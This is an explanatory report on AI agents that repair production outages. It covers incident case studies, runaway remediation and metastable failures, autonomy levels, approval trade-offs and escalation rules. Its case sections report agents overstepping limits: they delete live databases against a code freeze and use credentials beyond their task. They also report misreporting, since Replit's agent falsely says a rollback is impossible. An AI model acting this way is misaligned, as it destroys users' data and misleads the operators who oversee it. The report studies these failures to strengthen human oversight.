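Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This answer is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generated it afterwards in reply to a question that assumed fault. The command is much better evidence, since Crane and Railway both reproduce it.

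### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's agent. He then declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing. By SaaStr's count, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

The app's development and live versions shared one database, so the agent had direct access to live data. SaaStr admits it never imagined this arrangement. After some database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

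The freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr says the platform had no way to enforce it. Separate development and production databases would have kept the agent from accessing the live records regardless of what Lemkin typed. Replit began introducing them within days, and according to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development copy.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. SaaStr does not say how long the recovery took but believes the false claim nearly prevented it. It also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Operators should check the backups directly before accepting an agent's report that data is gone. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement.

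Few disputed who was responsible for the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable and, as NDTV reports, promised a refund and a postmortem. The Stack quotes documentation describing a rollback that covers database changes, so Lemkin could have found the remedy there. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, still describes the deletion as having "reportedly" happened.

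### Amazon's shop outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website suffered several outages within a week in March 2026. One blocked checkout, account access and pricing for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document Amazon prepared for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that the phrase was removed before the meeting.

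Amazon replied that only one of the outages involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied that AI had written any of the code involved. NDTV relays a report that Amazon's AI tool Q helped trigger a disruption on 2 March that lost Amazon about 120,000 orders, which may be the same incident.

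These outages should be classed separately from the other three because neither account describes an agent acting on production by itself. In Amazon's account, a person made the change on bad advice, which is the risk of using an agent that only investigates. According to the deleted phrase, AI helped write changes that people then released.

Other cases are not documented well enough to reconstruct. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions an agent that dropped 87 tables after a schema warning and another that deleted a cloud database and its snapshots. The software engineer Vanlightly discusses a deletion by Google's Gemini CLI, but that agent was working on the files of a user who was trying it out.

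### Whether any of these was a repair

None of the three documented cases shows an agent making an existing outage worse. In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the agents were doing ordinary development work, and the harm to users began with the agent's command. The AWS case comes closest to a repair, because Kiro was reportedly resolving an issue when it deleted the environment, but the public accounts do not mention any effect on customers before the deletion.

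The cases still matter for repair agents because each deletion came after the agent ran into a problem. Kiro encountered an unspecified issue, the PocketOS agent encountered a credential mismatch, and Replit's agent encountered empty query results. In at least the PocketOS case, the agent treated deletion as a fix. Repair agents run into problems constantly, and their operators deliberately give them production access.

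Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these cases. The sample is self-selected, since in two cases a founder posted about his own loss, and in the third employees talked to a newspaper. It leaves out companies that quietly restored their data and all the tasks that agents completed without damage. Counting entries in incident databases, such as the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, would not solve this, because entries can repeat early or disputed reports. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, but its summary does not mention the recovery. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) states as fact that AI caused the outages, which Amazon denies.

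### Common factors and the dispute over blame

| Factor | AWS, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | Replit, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited permissions | Yes: the operator's role, which was too broad | Yes: a token made for managing domains | Access came from a database shared by the development and live versions |
| No second approval | Reportedly: the usual two sign-offs did not prevent the change | Yes: the API acted at once | Yes: only written instructions stood in the way |
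| Irreversible command | Unclear: the environment could be rebuilt, reportedly in 13 hours | Yes through the API, though the host had other copies | No: the rollback worked |
| Backups within reach | Not known | Yes for those on the same volume, no for the offsite copies | The agent claimed to have destroyed them, but they survived |

In all three cases, the agent had more access than its task needed, and nobody had to approve the specific deletion. The other two factors mainly determined how long the damage lasted. PocketOS had the worst combination of these factors but recovered because its host kept backups that Crane did not know about.

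Amazon regards its outage as a failure of access control. Madden, writing on the blog of the database software maker Prisma, similarly describes cases of agents wiping databases as "tool failures". The argument is strong on prevention, because tighter permissions would probably have averted all three accidents whichever model was running, and a person with the same access could have made the same deletions. Written rules failed at both PocketOS and Replit, which supports Crane's demand that the API and its tokens enforce limits on an agent.

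PocketOS's token caused no reported damage until an agent went looking for one. An engineer with a credential problem in a test environment would more likely have replaced the credential or asked a colleague. Abdelwahab thinks that agents often misjudge what is production and what is not, and tend to carry on after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. He offers no data, and his employer has a reason to stress the agent's role. Amazon's claim that it has seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools is just as hard to check from outside. If Abdelwahab is right, a permission error that a company has left in place for years becomes urgent once an agent starts work there, and the access controls alone don't explain why the accident happened when it did.

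The access-control explanation is also less reassuring for repair agents than for coding agents, because repair agents need access to production to perform drains and rollbacks, while coding agents can do most of their work without it. Giving a repair agent its own identity and only the permissions its job requires can stop it from deleting a database, but it can still drain the wrong region because its job requires permission to drain regions.

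## How one wrong repair spreads and repeats

If an agent drains the wrong region, that region's traffic moves to the remaining regions. If the extra load makes those look faulty too, the agent may drain another. This is *runaway remediation*, a series of automatic repairs in which each one worsens the condition that triggers the next. The first mistake can be small, and every later repair can follow the operator's rules exactly.

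### Ten groups of servers and one false alarm

Suppose a service runs on ten groups of servers, each able to handle 100 requests a second. Customers send 800 requests a second, and a load balancer divides them equally among the groups. With n groups in service, each group's use, as a share of its capacity, is

800 / (100 × n)

Ten groups therefore run at 80%. The operator has noticed that failing groups tend to be heavily used, and adds a rule that drains any group above 95%.

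One group develops a real fault and passes 95%. The rule correctly drains it, and the other nine settle at 88.9%. Then a monitoring error shows a healthy group above 95%, and the rule drains that one too. The remaining eight now run at 100%, which is also above 95%, so the rule drains them all and the service goes down.

Draining one group at a time would only slow the collapse. After the first drain, the remaining seven groups would face 114% of their capacity, and after the second, the remaining six would face 133%. Without the rule, all eight groups would have been slow at 100% of capacity but would have kept serving most customers.

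The rule assumes that high use comes from a fault inside the group. That was true of the first group, but by the time eight are left, the high use comes from the drains. A second real fault would have started the same collapse as the false alarm did, because the service needs nine groups to stay below 95%. At a peak with 10% more traffic, the first drain, though correct, would have been enough to start it, because the remaining nine groups would run at 97.8%. A check that the remaining groups can carry the load would have blocked the drain that started the collapse.

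An operator can spot this pattern by plotting the number of groups in service alongside their average use. In a runaway, use jumps on untouched groups shortly after each drain. If the fault were spreading by itself, its timing would not be expected to match the repairs.

### A wrong diagnosis that nobody revisits

In the example, a monitor raised the false alarm, but an agent can also raise one itself by settling on a wrong cause and building on it. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 attempts by AI agents to diagnose faults in a test application. In one, the agent reached the faulty service but never looked at its metrics. It went back to the service that showed the symptom and named that as the cause. If the agent had been free to act, it would probably have repaired a service that was only showing the effects of a fault elsewhere. In other failed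 attempts, agents drifted to unrelated services or repeated the same shallow queries.

An early error persists because the model chooses each step from a record of its earlier steps and conclusions. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) notes that the order in which an agent retrieves, summarises and presents evidence affects what the model concludes. If the agent writes in its first summary that demand has risen, its later queries are likely to be about demand.

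A wrong repair can appear to confirm the diagnosis behind it. In the online shop, an agent that blames rising demand would add payment servers. Each new server starts with an empty cache, so latency improves for a while. But the new servers run the same faulty release. When their memory fills, the agent sees what looks like a further rise in demand and adds more servers.

To catch this, the on-call engineer can look for the last new evidence in the agent's record. If the agent has since only cited its earlier conclusion or repeated a query, nothing new has tested the diagnosis. The engineer can also check something else that would be true if the diagnosis were right, such as a rise in separate orders at the shop.

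Some of these errors can be corrected. Lu and colleagues built a prototype that checks whether the evidence supports the agent's reasoning, and it raised the share of correctly located faults by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the setup. They measured only diagnosis, so the effect on repairs is unknown.

### Readings that are out of date

A correct diagnosis can become wrong before the agent acts on it. Suppose that every minute an agent checks a graph of average use over the past five minutes. After a successful repair, the graph stays too high for several minutes because it still includes readings from before the repair. The repair appears to have failed at each check, so the agent could make four more changes before the average catches up.

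Google's AI Operator waits for a set period after each repair before judging the result, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe. The wait must be longer than the time the repair takes to work plus the telemetry delay, and both can grow during an outage. Bilal and colleagues list outdated evidence among the new types of failure that language-model agents bring to operations, but conventional automation can also act on outdated evidence, as the AWS outage described below shows.

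Timestamps provide evidence of this mechanism. If the newest reading used to choose a repair is older than the last change to the system before that repair, the agent acted on a state that may no longer have existed.

### Retries that keep a service down

Removing the original fault doesn't always end an overload. Suppose the shop's payment service can process 1,000 calls a second, customers place 800 orders a second, and checkout retries each unanswered call twice. A short fault lets a long queue build up. Once the wait exceeds checkout's time limit, every order produces three calls, or 2,400 a second in total. The payment service then uses all its capacity on calls that have already timed out. No order completes in time, so the retries continue even after the fault is gone.

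*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term *metastable failure* for an overload that sustains itself in this way. Bronson and colleagues regard the feedback loop as the root cause because many different triggers can lead to the same state (quoted in Brooker, 2021). In the shop's case, the service can no longer handle the 800 orders it handled easily an hour earlier. The queue starts to shrink only when calls fall below 1,000 a second, or about 333 orders. The operator has to turn most customers away for a while, stop the retries, or more than double the capacity.

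Metastable failures are a regular part of severe outages. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 cases at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by shedding load, such as by dropping or throttling requests. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. The reports often lacked detail, so the classification involved judgement.

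A repair can trigger an overload that lasts. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second, or 3,000 with a cache that answers 90% of them. If someone restarts the cache and empties it, all 3,000 requests a second go to the database. The database may then answer too slowly to refill the cache, so the overload continues.

Metastable failures are a particular problem for an agent that tests hypotheses by acting. A release can trigger retries that keep latency high even after the agent rolls the release back. The agent then counts the high latency against its diagnosis, even though the diagnosis was correct. If it drops that diagnosis, it will look for another cause and make another change, perhaps one that removes capacity. The agents that misdiagnosed SREGym's retry problems would have been at risk of this.

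An operator should suspect a metastable failure when the trigger is gone and customer demand is normal, but the service still receives several calls for each order and completes few of them. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using queueing models, simulations and emulated services to find the risk of such failures in advance. The paper demonstrates the method on a simple example, but a large production system has far more settings to model.

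### Conflicting repairs and lost evidence

Two controllers can each work correctly and still undo each other's changes. For example, one agent adds payment servers because latency is high, and a second agent, which manages costs, removes them because they look idle. The first agent then detects too few servers and adds them again. Kubernetes can cause the same conflict without any AI, since it resets whatever differs from the declared state, including an agent's emergency fix. In the change log, the same setting alternates between two values, and a different account makes each change. If both agents use one account, the log looks like a single agent repeatedly reversing its own changes.

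A restart can prolong an incident by destroying evidence of its cause. It clears the program's memory, its waiting requests and often its temporary files. In the shop, the contents of the payment service's memory would have shown which objects filled the cache. After the restart, an agent finds a healthy service and no sign of the cause. When the memory fills again, the agent restarts the service again and erases the evidence it needs to end the cycle. One warning sign is a graph of memory use that climbs steadily and drops suddenly at each restart. Another is a process that started after the incident began.

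### The AWS outage of October 2025

Most of these mechanisms appeared together in an AWS outage two months before the Kiro incident. The outage lasted from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 p.m. the next day, Pacific time. All the automation that AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes is conventional.

It began with DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Other programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes plans that list which load balancers to use. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Two of the copies got in each other's way:

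1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It then ran into unusual delays as it worked through the list of addresses.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans. A second Enactor applied the newest one everywhere and started a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check, which was by then out of date.
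4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and this removed every network address for the regional service.

The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

DynamoDB's recovery set off the next failure. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, uses a management program that must hold a lease on each physical machine before it can start new virtual servers there. The leases depended on DynamoDB and had been expiring since the outage began. When the database came back, the program tried to renew so many leases that the work timed out, and new attempts joined the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It also fits the description of a metastable failure, because it continued after the trigger was gone.

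AWS had no established procedure for recovering from the failure. After trying several other steps, engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting selected hosts of the management program at 4:14 a.m. The restarts fixed the problem by clearing the program's queues, and by 5:28 a.m. it held leases on all its machines.

Automatic repairs then began to remove working capacity, much as in the ten-group example. The EC2 failure had left a backlog of network settings for new virtual servers. The health-check system for AWS's Network Load Balancer brought some of these servers into service before their settings had fully arrived. Checks alternated between failing and passing, even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. The system took capacity out of service each time a check failed and returned it when the check passed.

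This back-and-forth overloaded the health-check system. Its checks slowed down, and the delays triggered an automatic failover between data-centre zones, which took out more capacity. Customers got connection errors where the remaining capacity could not carry the traffic. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., but engineers did not switch off the automatic failover until 9:36 a.m. That brought all the healthy capacity back and resolved the errors. They switched the failover on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 recovered. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover.

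When credentials expired on the servers of Redshift, AWS's data-warehouse service, automation tried to replace the servers. EC2 could not start new ones, so the replacements stalled halfway and customers could not query the affected databases. Engineers finished restoring the databases at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, nearly 14 hours after the main event had ended.

### What changes when the controller is an AI agent

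An agent could do better than the fixed rule in the ten-group example, which checks one group at a time and so cannot detect that all eight groups became busy at the same moment. An agent that examines the groups together might detect this and stop.

However, an agent also has more ways to make things worse. If a drain fails, the agent might try a restart, then a rollback, then extra servers. An engineer who joins at that point finds four different changes and no rule that explains them. The runaway is harder to recognise because no action repeats. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent's mistakes can spread further and faster than a human operator's, but give no measurements.

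The agent also explains each of its actions, and a wrong explanation can sound right. *CloudIR-Bench* describes an incident in which file uploads failed after someone changed the configuration of a global load balancer. The model named the correct component but blamed a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". Its answer still scored well on automatic measures that compare wording, because it shared phrases with the correct answer. Such phrases could also mislead an engineer who skims the explanation into approving the wrong repair.

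Agents can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose a company runs an agent in each of two regions, and each agent has a 5% chance of wrongly draining its region during a certain kind of traffic spike. If their errors are independent, both regions go down in 0.25% of such spikes. If the agents always make the mistake together, both go down in 5%, or twenty times as often. Real agents will fall somewhere in between. Using a different model for each agent may help less than an operator expects. Lu and colleagues found that the mix of failure types was more alike across models running in the same agent framework (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) than across frameworks.

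Safety engineers can look for such problems before they occur, using methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines each action a controller can take. For a drain, the analyst would ask what happens if the agent fails to drain a faulty group, drains a healthy one, drains too early or too late, or leaves a group drained for too long. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside an AI company. It concludes that delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise valid control actions ineffective, and that everyday variation can gradually weaken safeguards. The paper analyzes a scenario pieced together from public documents and does not test a running agent. A coding agent also differs from one that repairs outages.

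Operators who want such an analysis of their own agent should not leave it to a language model. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out hazard analyses on their own, including one with STPA. Both models failed to consider the system as a whole or follow up on their earlier answers. The experiment tested models as safety analysts, so it does not directly show how often repair agents cause harm.

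In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) makes the most direct argument that repair agents will make outages worse. He regards putting an agent on call as a form of control automation, and considers agents the most complex software ever built. Some of that complexity is necessary because, under Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, a controller must be more complex to handle more situations. But complexity also makes the controller's behaviour harder to predict, and Hochstein argues that unexpected behaviour in complex control systems contributes to the worst failures.

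He expects agents to fix many incidents, then eventually face one that is too complex for them and make it worse with their repairs. People will join only after several failed attempts, and they will have to understand the original fault, the agents' changes and the agents themselves, possibly while the agents keep making changes.

Hochstein supports this forecast mainly by reasoning and by comparison with aviation accidents. His AI example is a security incident in which OpenAI's agents pursued their goals by means that no reasonable colleague would have used. The incident shows that agents can surprise their operators, but those agents were not repairing an outage. The AWS outage supports part of his argument more directly, because engineers had to switch off an automatic repair before the service could recover.

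Hochstein is replying to Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea that agents should respond first and page a person only when they meet something new. They disagree about whether an agent can tell that an incident is beyond it before it starts changing things. Benchmark results support Hochstein. Stratus and Claude Code, for example, diagnosed an application fault every time SREGym gave them a failing disk, and an agent that confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to page anyone.

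## Deciding what the agent may do alone and when it must call a person

Operators can't rely on an agent to ask for help, so they have to decide in advance which repairs it may make alone and which events require it to call a person. They express this decision as an *autonomy level*, a grade that specifies which steps of the response the agent performs and which need a person. Bilal and colleagues define a level by the tools the agent may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the checks it cannot bypass. An operator can set these separately for each action, so the same agent might restart a process alone but need approval for a drain.

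### Sorting the actions

The operator first lists everything the agent's tools and credentials allow, which may be more than anyone intended, as with PocketOS's token. The list should include each action's settings, because restarting one payment process is different from restarting all of them. Some products allow too many actions to list. Microsoft says its Azure SRE Agent can run any command that an engineer could run in Azure's command-line tool. For such an agent, the operator can list the few commands the agent needs and block the rest or require approval for them.

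The operator then grades each action by its reversibility, its blast radius, the familiarity of the incident and the harm from delay. Reversibility depends partly on how long it takes to undo the action. AWS could rebuild the environment that Kiro reportedly deleted, but the interruption is said to have lasted 13 hours. The operator should treat an action as irreversible if undoing it would take longer than the outage it is meant to fix.

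The operator should assume the agent picks the wrong target at the busiest hour when estimating blast radius. The ten-group service, for example, could lose one group at normal load but not at peak.

The same action can appear on the list twice, because its familiarity depends on the incident. Rolling back a release is routine if errors began twenty minutes after it, but a guess if nobody has changed the service for a week. Fixed software should decide which case applies by comparing the alert, the service and the time of the last release with a written entry. The agent is a poor judge of familiarity, as the failing disk in SREGym showed.

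Losses to users while the agent waits for an answer can justify skipping approval for a small, reversible action. They should never justify skipping it for an irreversible one, because people under pressure are most tempted to make that exception when they understand the fault least.

In its general guidance on agents, AWS recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility into three tiers: the agent acts alone, acts and notifies someone, or asks first. A fourth tier, for actions the agent may never take, is worth adding. The shop's operator might arrive at these grades:

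| Action | Can it be undone? | Harm if wrong | Cost of delay | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query telemetry and post findings | Nothing to undo | A misled engineer | High | Alone |
| Restart one payment process | The process returns in seconds, but the contents of its memory are lost | A few failed payments | High | Alone, after saving the evidence |
| Roll back a payment release made within the past hour | In minutes | Possible errors for every paying customer | High | Alone, and notify |
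| Roll back the payment service with no recent release | In minutes, but it may reopen a security hole meanwhile | The same, with less reason to expect a benefit | High | Ask first |
| Drain a region | In minutes, unless the other regions overload | Everyone, in the worst case | High | Ask first |
| Delete a storage volume | No | Permanent loss of data | Low, since deletion rarely ends an outage | Never |

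### Google's five levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the scale that Google uses. Software does the monitoring at every level, and the levels differ in who performs the remaining steps:

| Level | Investigates | Approves | Carries out the action | Handles repairs that need several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | AI | Person | Person | Person |
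| L2, partial autonomy | AI | Person | AI | Person |
| L3, high autonomy | AI | AI | AI | Person |
| L4, full autonomy | AI | AI | AI | AI |

At L2, the agent prepares the change and a person approves it. At L3, the agent makes the change alone, but only in specific situations that engineers defined beforehand, and it often notifies someone. At L4, the agent can handle incidents that no simple runbook covers. It can plan a sequence of actions, watch the results, try something else if the first action fails, and reverse an action that makes things worse. Google considers the step from L2 to L3 critical and requires much stricter evidence for it, the kind that replayed incidents provide.

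AI Operator, the agent that responds first to many of Google's production alerts, works at two of these levels. It needs an engineer's approval for critical operations (L2) and repairs minor incidents alone (L3). Google doesn't publish how it decides which level applies, but it names the routine incidents it wants agents to take over, such as a local shortage of capacity or a known type of task failure that passes quickly.

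The agent runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how engineers handled similar incidents, and can start more agents to look into specific details. The on-call engineer can read its reasoning on a page, comment on any step, or redirect the investigation. If the agent can't find the cause, or if the incident falls outside its permitted limits, it calls a person immediately.

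Google can also change the level during an incident. When AI Operator requests to drain a location on its own, software checks the request. If the software finds an elevated risk, for example during a regional peak, it downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer.

Google's definitions describe AI Operator less well after a failed repair. Below L4, people are supposed to handle multi-step work, yet if the alert persists after the agent's first repair, it investigates again and forms a new plan. Papapanagiotou and colleagues mention rate limits for agents in general but no maximum number of repairs per incident, and they don't explain whether a second attempt at a minor incident needs approval. An operator who copies the scale should decide both.

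### What Azure and AWS let customers choose

In review mode, Azure SRE Agent needs approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so it can still send emails or post to Teams without asking. Customers can control these actions by setting an allow, ask or deny rule for each tool, which overrides the mode.

Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, but a new incident response plan starts in autonomous mode. An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation gave review as the default for these plans and described an agent-wide setting that capped all of them. That setting still starts at review, but it now applies only to plans with no mode of their own, so customers should check the mode of every plan. Withholding permissions also provides some protection because, according to Microsoft, an autonomous agent that lacks permission for a change must ask a user for temporary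 access.

Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch to autonomous mode for the patterns they always approve. A team that has 20 incidents a month would see roughly 10 to 20 incidents of all kinds in that time, too few to show that the agent rarely does harm. Engineers may also be approving every proposal because they have stopped reading them.

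Until 25 August 2026, AWS DevOps Agent could investigate but not change anything. Takayama (2026) tested the new ability within days in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. A customer must register a role for the agent and turn the feature on, and an operator must then approve every change. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes how the agent pauses until someone approves or rejects the request, then resumes. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), which sets out the role's permissions, also refers to operator-approved changes.

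Even with approval, the agent can make only the changes on a list that AWS maintains. It does not delete resources. The AWS documentation that Takayama quotes leaves deletion to operators using their own credentials. That rule would prevent an accident like the one at PocketOS.

The closed list also blocks useful repairs. Takayama broke a demonstration system by removing the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent planned to restore the rule but could not, because that operation was not on the list. For a second fault, a missing network route, the agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered.

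On Google's scale, AWS's product works at L2 for every change, while Azure's ranges from L1, in a read-only mode for monitoring, to at least L3. AWS's rules may change soon. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), a machine-written news alert, reports a successor called AWS Ops Agent but does not describe its approval rules.

### When waiting costs more than a mistake

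Grades such as "high" and "low" don't show how much risk a faster repair is worth, so it helps to compare expected costs. Let qa be the chance that the agent chooses a wrong action, and qh the chance that a wrong action still goes ahead after a person has reviewed it. H is the cost of a wrong action, d is the minutes spent waiting for approval, and c is the cost of the outage per minute.

If the agent acts alone, the expected cost of mistakes is qa × H. With approval, it is qh × H, but the outage also continues for d minutes at a cost of d × c. Acting alone is cheaper when

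qa × H < qh × H + d × c

or, after subtracting qh × H from both sides,

(qa − qh) × H < d × c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent is wrong 5% of the time, a wrong action still gets past the person 2% of the time, approval takes 10 minutes, and the outage costs $1,000 a minute. Waiting for approval then costs $10,000, and review prevents a wrong action in 3% of cases. Review breaks even when H, the harm from a wrong action, is $10,000 / 0.03, or about $333,000. The agent can do a restart alone if it could cause $20,000 of damage, because review would save only $600 on average. A deletion that could cost $5 million needs approval, because review would save $150,000 on average.

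The break-even point moves with the time of day. It falls to about $67,000 if an engineer at a desk answers in two minutes and rises to $500,000 if a sleeping engineer takes 15. This appears to justify more autonomy at night, but a wrong repair may also run longer then before anyone notices, which would raise H.

The rule is most misleading when H is occasionally enormous. Suppose a wrong drain usually costs $20,000, but one in a hundred takes down every region and costs $50 million. The average is then about $520,000, well above the break-even point. After 30 wrong drains, an operator would still have a 74% chance of never having seen the expensive kind, and would then conclude from experience that drains pass the rule. Irreversible actions and those with the largest blast radius should therefore stay in the "never" and "ask first" tiers, whatever the calculation shows.

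qa is also uncertain, so the operator should use the upper bound from testing, and a separate value for unfamiliar incidents. If the agent is wrong in 25% of unfamiliar incidents and review reduces that to 10%, the break-even H drops from $333,000 to about $67,000.

Approvals that nobody reads also distort the rule. If the engineer clicks "approve" every time, qh rises to 5%, the difference becomes zero, and the rule lets the agent carry out even the $5 million deletion alone. Dropping an unread approval makes sense because it adds only delay, but the deletion still has an expected cost of $250,000, so the operator should improve the review or forbid the action. Budichenko (2026), in slides for SREcon, a conference for reliability engineers, claims that human approval doesn't work because people rubber-stamp AI suggestions. That is one practitioner's opinion, and too sweeping, but Papapanagiotou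 and colleagues also expect rubber-stamping from engineers who have to review large amounts of AI-written code. An operator can estimate qh by including some wrong proposals in drills and counting how many the engineers approve.

Asking for fewer approvals leaves engineers more time to read each one. AWS advises that each request describe the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. It also recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. For a risky repair, the safe default is to leave production unchanged. Approvals should expire as well. If someone approves a drain 40 minutes after the agent proposed it, the other regions may no longer have room for the traffic, so the agent needs to check their capacity again before it acts.

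### When the agent must call a person

An incident can start within the agent's limits and later move outside them, so the operator needs escalation rules that apply throughout the response. Ordinary software should check as many of these rules as possible.

| Reason to call | A test that software can apply |
|---|---|
| Unknown cause | The agent has not named a cause and a check that could have disproved it |
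| Failed first repair | Users still get errors after the waiting period set for that repair |
| Time limit reached | A clock that starts with the alert runs out |
| Conflicting evidence | A reading contradicts the diagnosis, such as flat orders when the agent blames rising demand |
| Irreversible step | The next action is on the operator's list of irreversible ones |
| Rising severity | The share of failed requests, or the number of affected services, crosses a set threshold |

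A failed first repair is often a sign that the diagnosis is wrong. In SREGym, Stratus made about twice as many repair attempts when its diagnosis was wrong as when it was right. Even with a right diagnosis it averaged nearly two attempts, so some calls to an engineer after one failure will be unnecessary. But an unnecessary call takes only a few minutes of the engineer's time, which is better than another wrong change to a system that is already failing. The agent can keep investigating with read-only access until the engineer arrives.

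How long the agent may work alone before paging an engineer depends on how much of the service is down. Suppose checkout has failed completely and the target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime a month. If the agent works alone for ten minutes without fixing the fault, the engineer then takes four to reach a laptop, and diagnosis by hand takes 10 to 45, the outage will last 24 to 59 minutes. For a total outage, the alarm should page the engineer at once, while the agent investigates. If only 1% of requests fail, the agent's ten minutes use up the equivalent of six seconds of total outage, and it makes sense to let the engineer sleep.

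Conflicting evidence is the hardest of these conditions for calling a person to test, because someone has to write down beforehand what evidence to expect if each diagnosis is right. This is feasible for common diagnoses. For example, if demand is rising, there should be more separate orders, and if a bad release caused the errors, it should have gone out before they began. For other diagnoses, the operator can have a second model look for contradictions, though it may make the same mistake as the first.

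An agent's stated confidence can't reliably replace these tests, because the same model produces it from the same evidence as the diagnosis, and whatever made the diagnosis wrong can also inflate the confidence. Claude repeatedly gave Palcuie a diagnosis of increased demand when the cache had failed. If it had attached a confidence of 95% each time, a rule to call a person when confidence fell below 90% would never have triggered a call.

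An operator can check past incidents to see how often the agent was right when it reported 90% confidence. This may produce a usable threshold for familiar faults, but it reveals little about new ones, where calling a person matters most. Google has its agents log their confidence along with their reasoning, which helps reviewers and is safer than using the confidence score to decide whether to page someone.

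### An alarm that the agent cannot silence

All these rules can fail if the agent is the only thing that can call a person. It may be stuck in a loop, or the outage may have cut its connection to the model or to the paging service. At an AI company, the agent may depend on the model that is down. Malesevic and Heiser require every such agent at Google to have a defined backup, automated or manual, and want business continuity plans to cover AI failures.

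The simplest backup is a fixed alarm that monitors what customers experience and pages the on-call engineer through its own connection, whatever the agent is doing. For example, it might page whenever more than 5% of checkouts have failed for five minutes. The agent may add its findings to the page, but it must not be able to delay the page, acknowledge it, or prevent it by lowering the incident's severity.

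This alarm will wake people for some incidents that the agent would have fixed a minute later. Operators can make this less common by reserving the alarm for serious harm and letting the agent sort the lesser alerts. Anthropic uses a version of this for its build and test system. Fixed rules raise the alerts, and both the rules and the agent can escalate them. The agent reads every relevant alert and uses written criteria to decide whether to page someone or wait until morning.

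Anthropic's example of such a criterion also shows why the agent's judgement needs a backup. In the example, the agent should page someone if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment window, and otherwise make a note in a file. An agent that followed this literally would only make a note if a release broke half of all requests during a deployment window. A fixed alarm with a higher threshold and no exception for deployments would alert someone.

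### What a handover must contain

When the call comes, the engineer needs to know what state the system is in and what the agent has done to it. AI Operator posts its entire investigation to the incident page so that the engineer doesn't have to start again. AWS passes the investigation along in a similar way when a customer escalates to its support staff, according to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*. A complete history is valuable, but someone who woke up two minutes ago needs a short summary above it. For the shop, it might read:

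> Checkout has failed for about 18% of customers since 02:10, and the share is rising. I restarted payment process 3 at 02:16, after saving its memory. Latency fell but had risen again by 02:31, so I am calling you because the first repair failed. I have made no other changes, and nothing is still running. The likely cause is the 01:40 payment release, because memory has climbed since then on every machine that runs it and on no others. I can't yet explain why two machines with that release show no errors. I ruled out higher demand because the number of separate orders is flat, and a database fault because database response times are normal. Should we roll back to the previous version? This would also remove a security fix. We could reverse the rollback by deploying the 01:40 release again. The rollback will have succeeded if response times return to target and stay there for 30 minutes.

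The changes come near the top because the engineer may otherwise mistake their effects for the original fault. Each statement should link to the query behind it so that the engineer can check it without trusting the agent's wording. Malesevic and Heiser also want agents to explain which options they considered and rejected. This saves the engineer from repeating the same checks and, like the unexplained observation, may reveal that the agent dismissed the right answer too soon.

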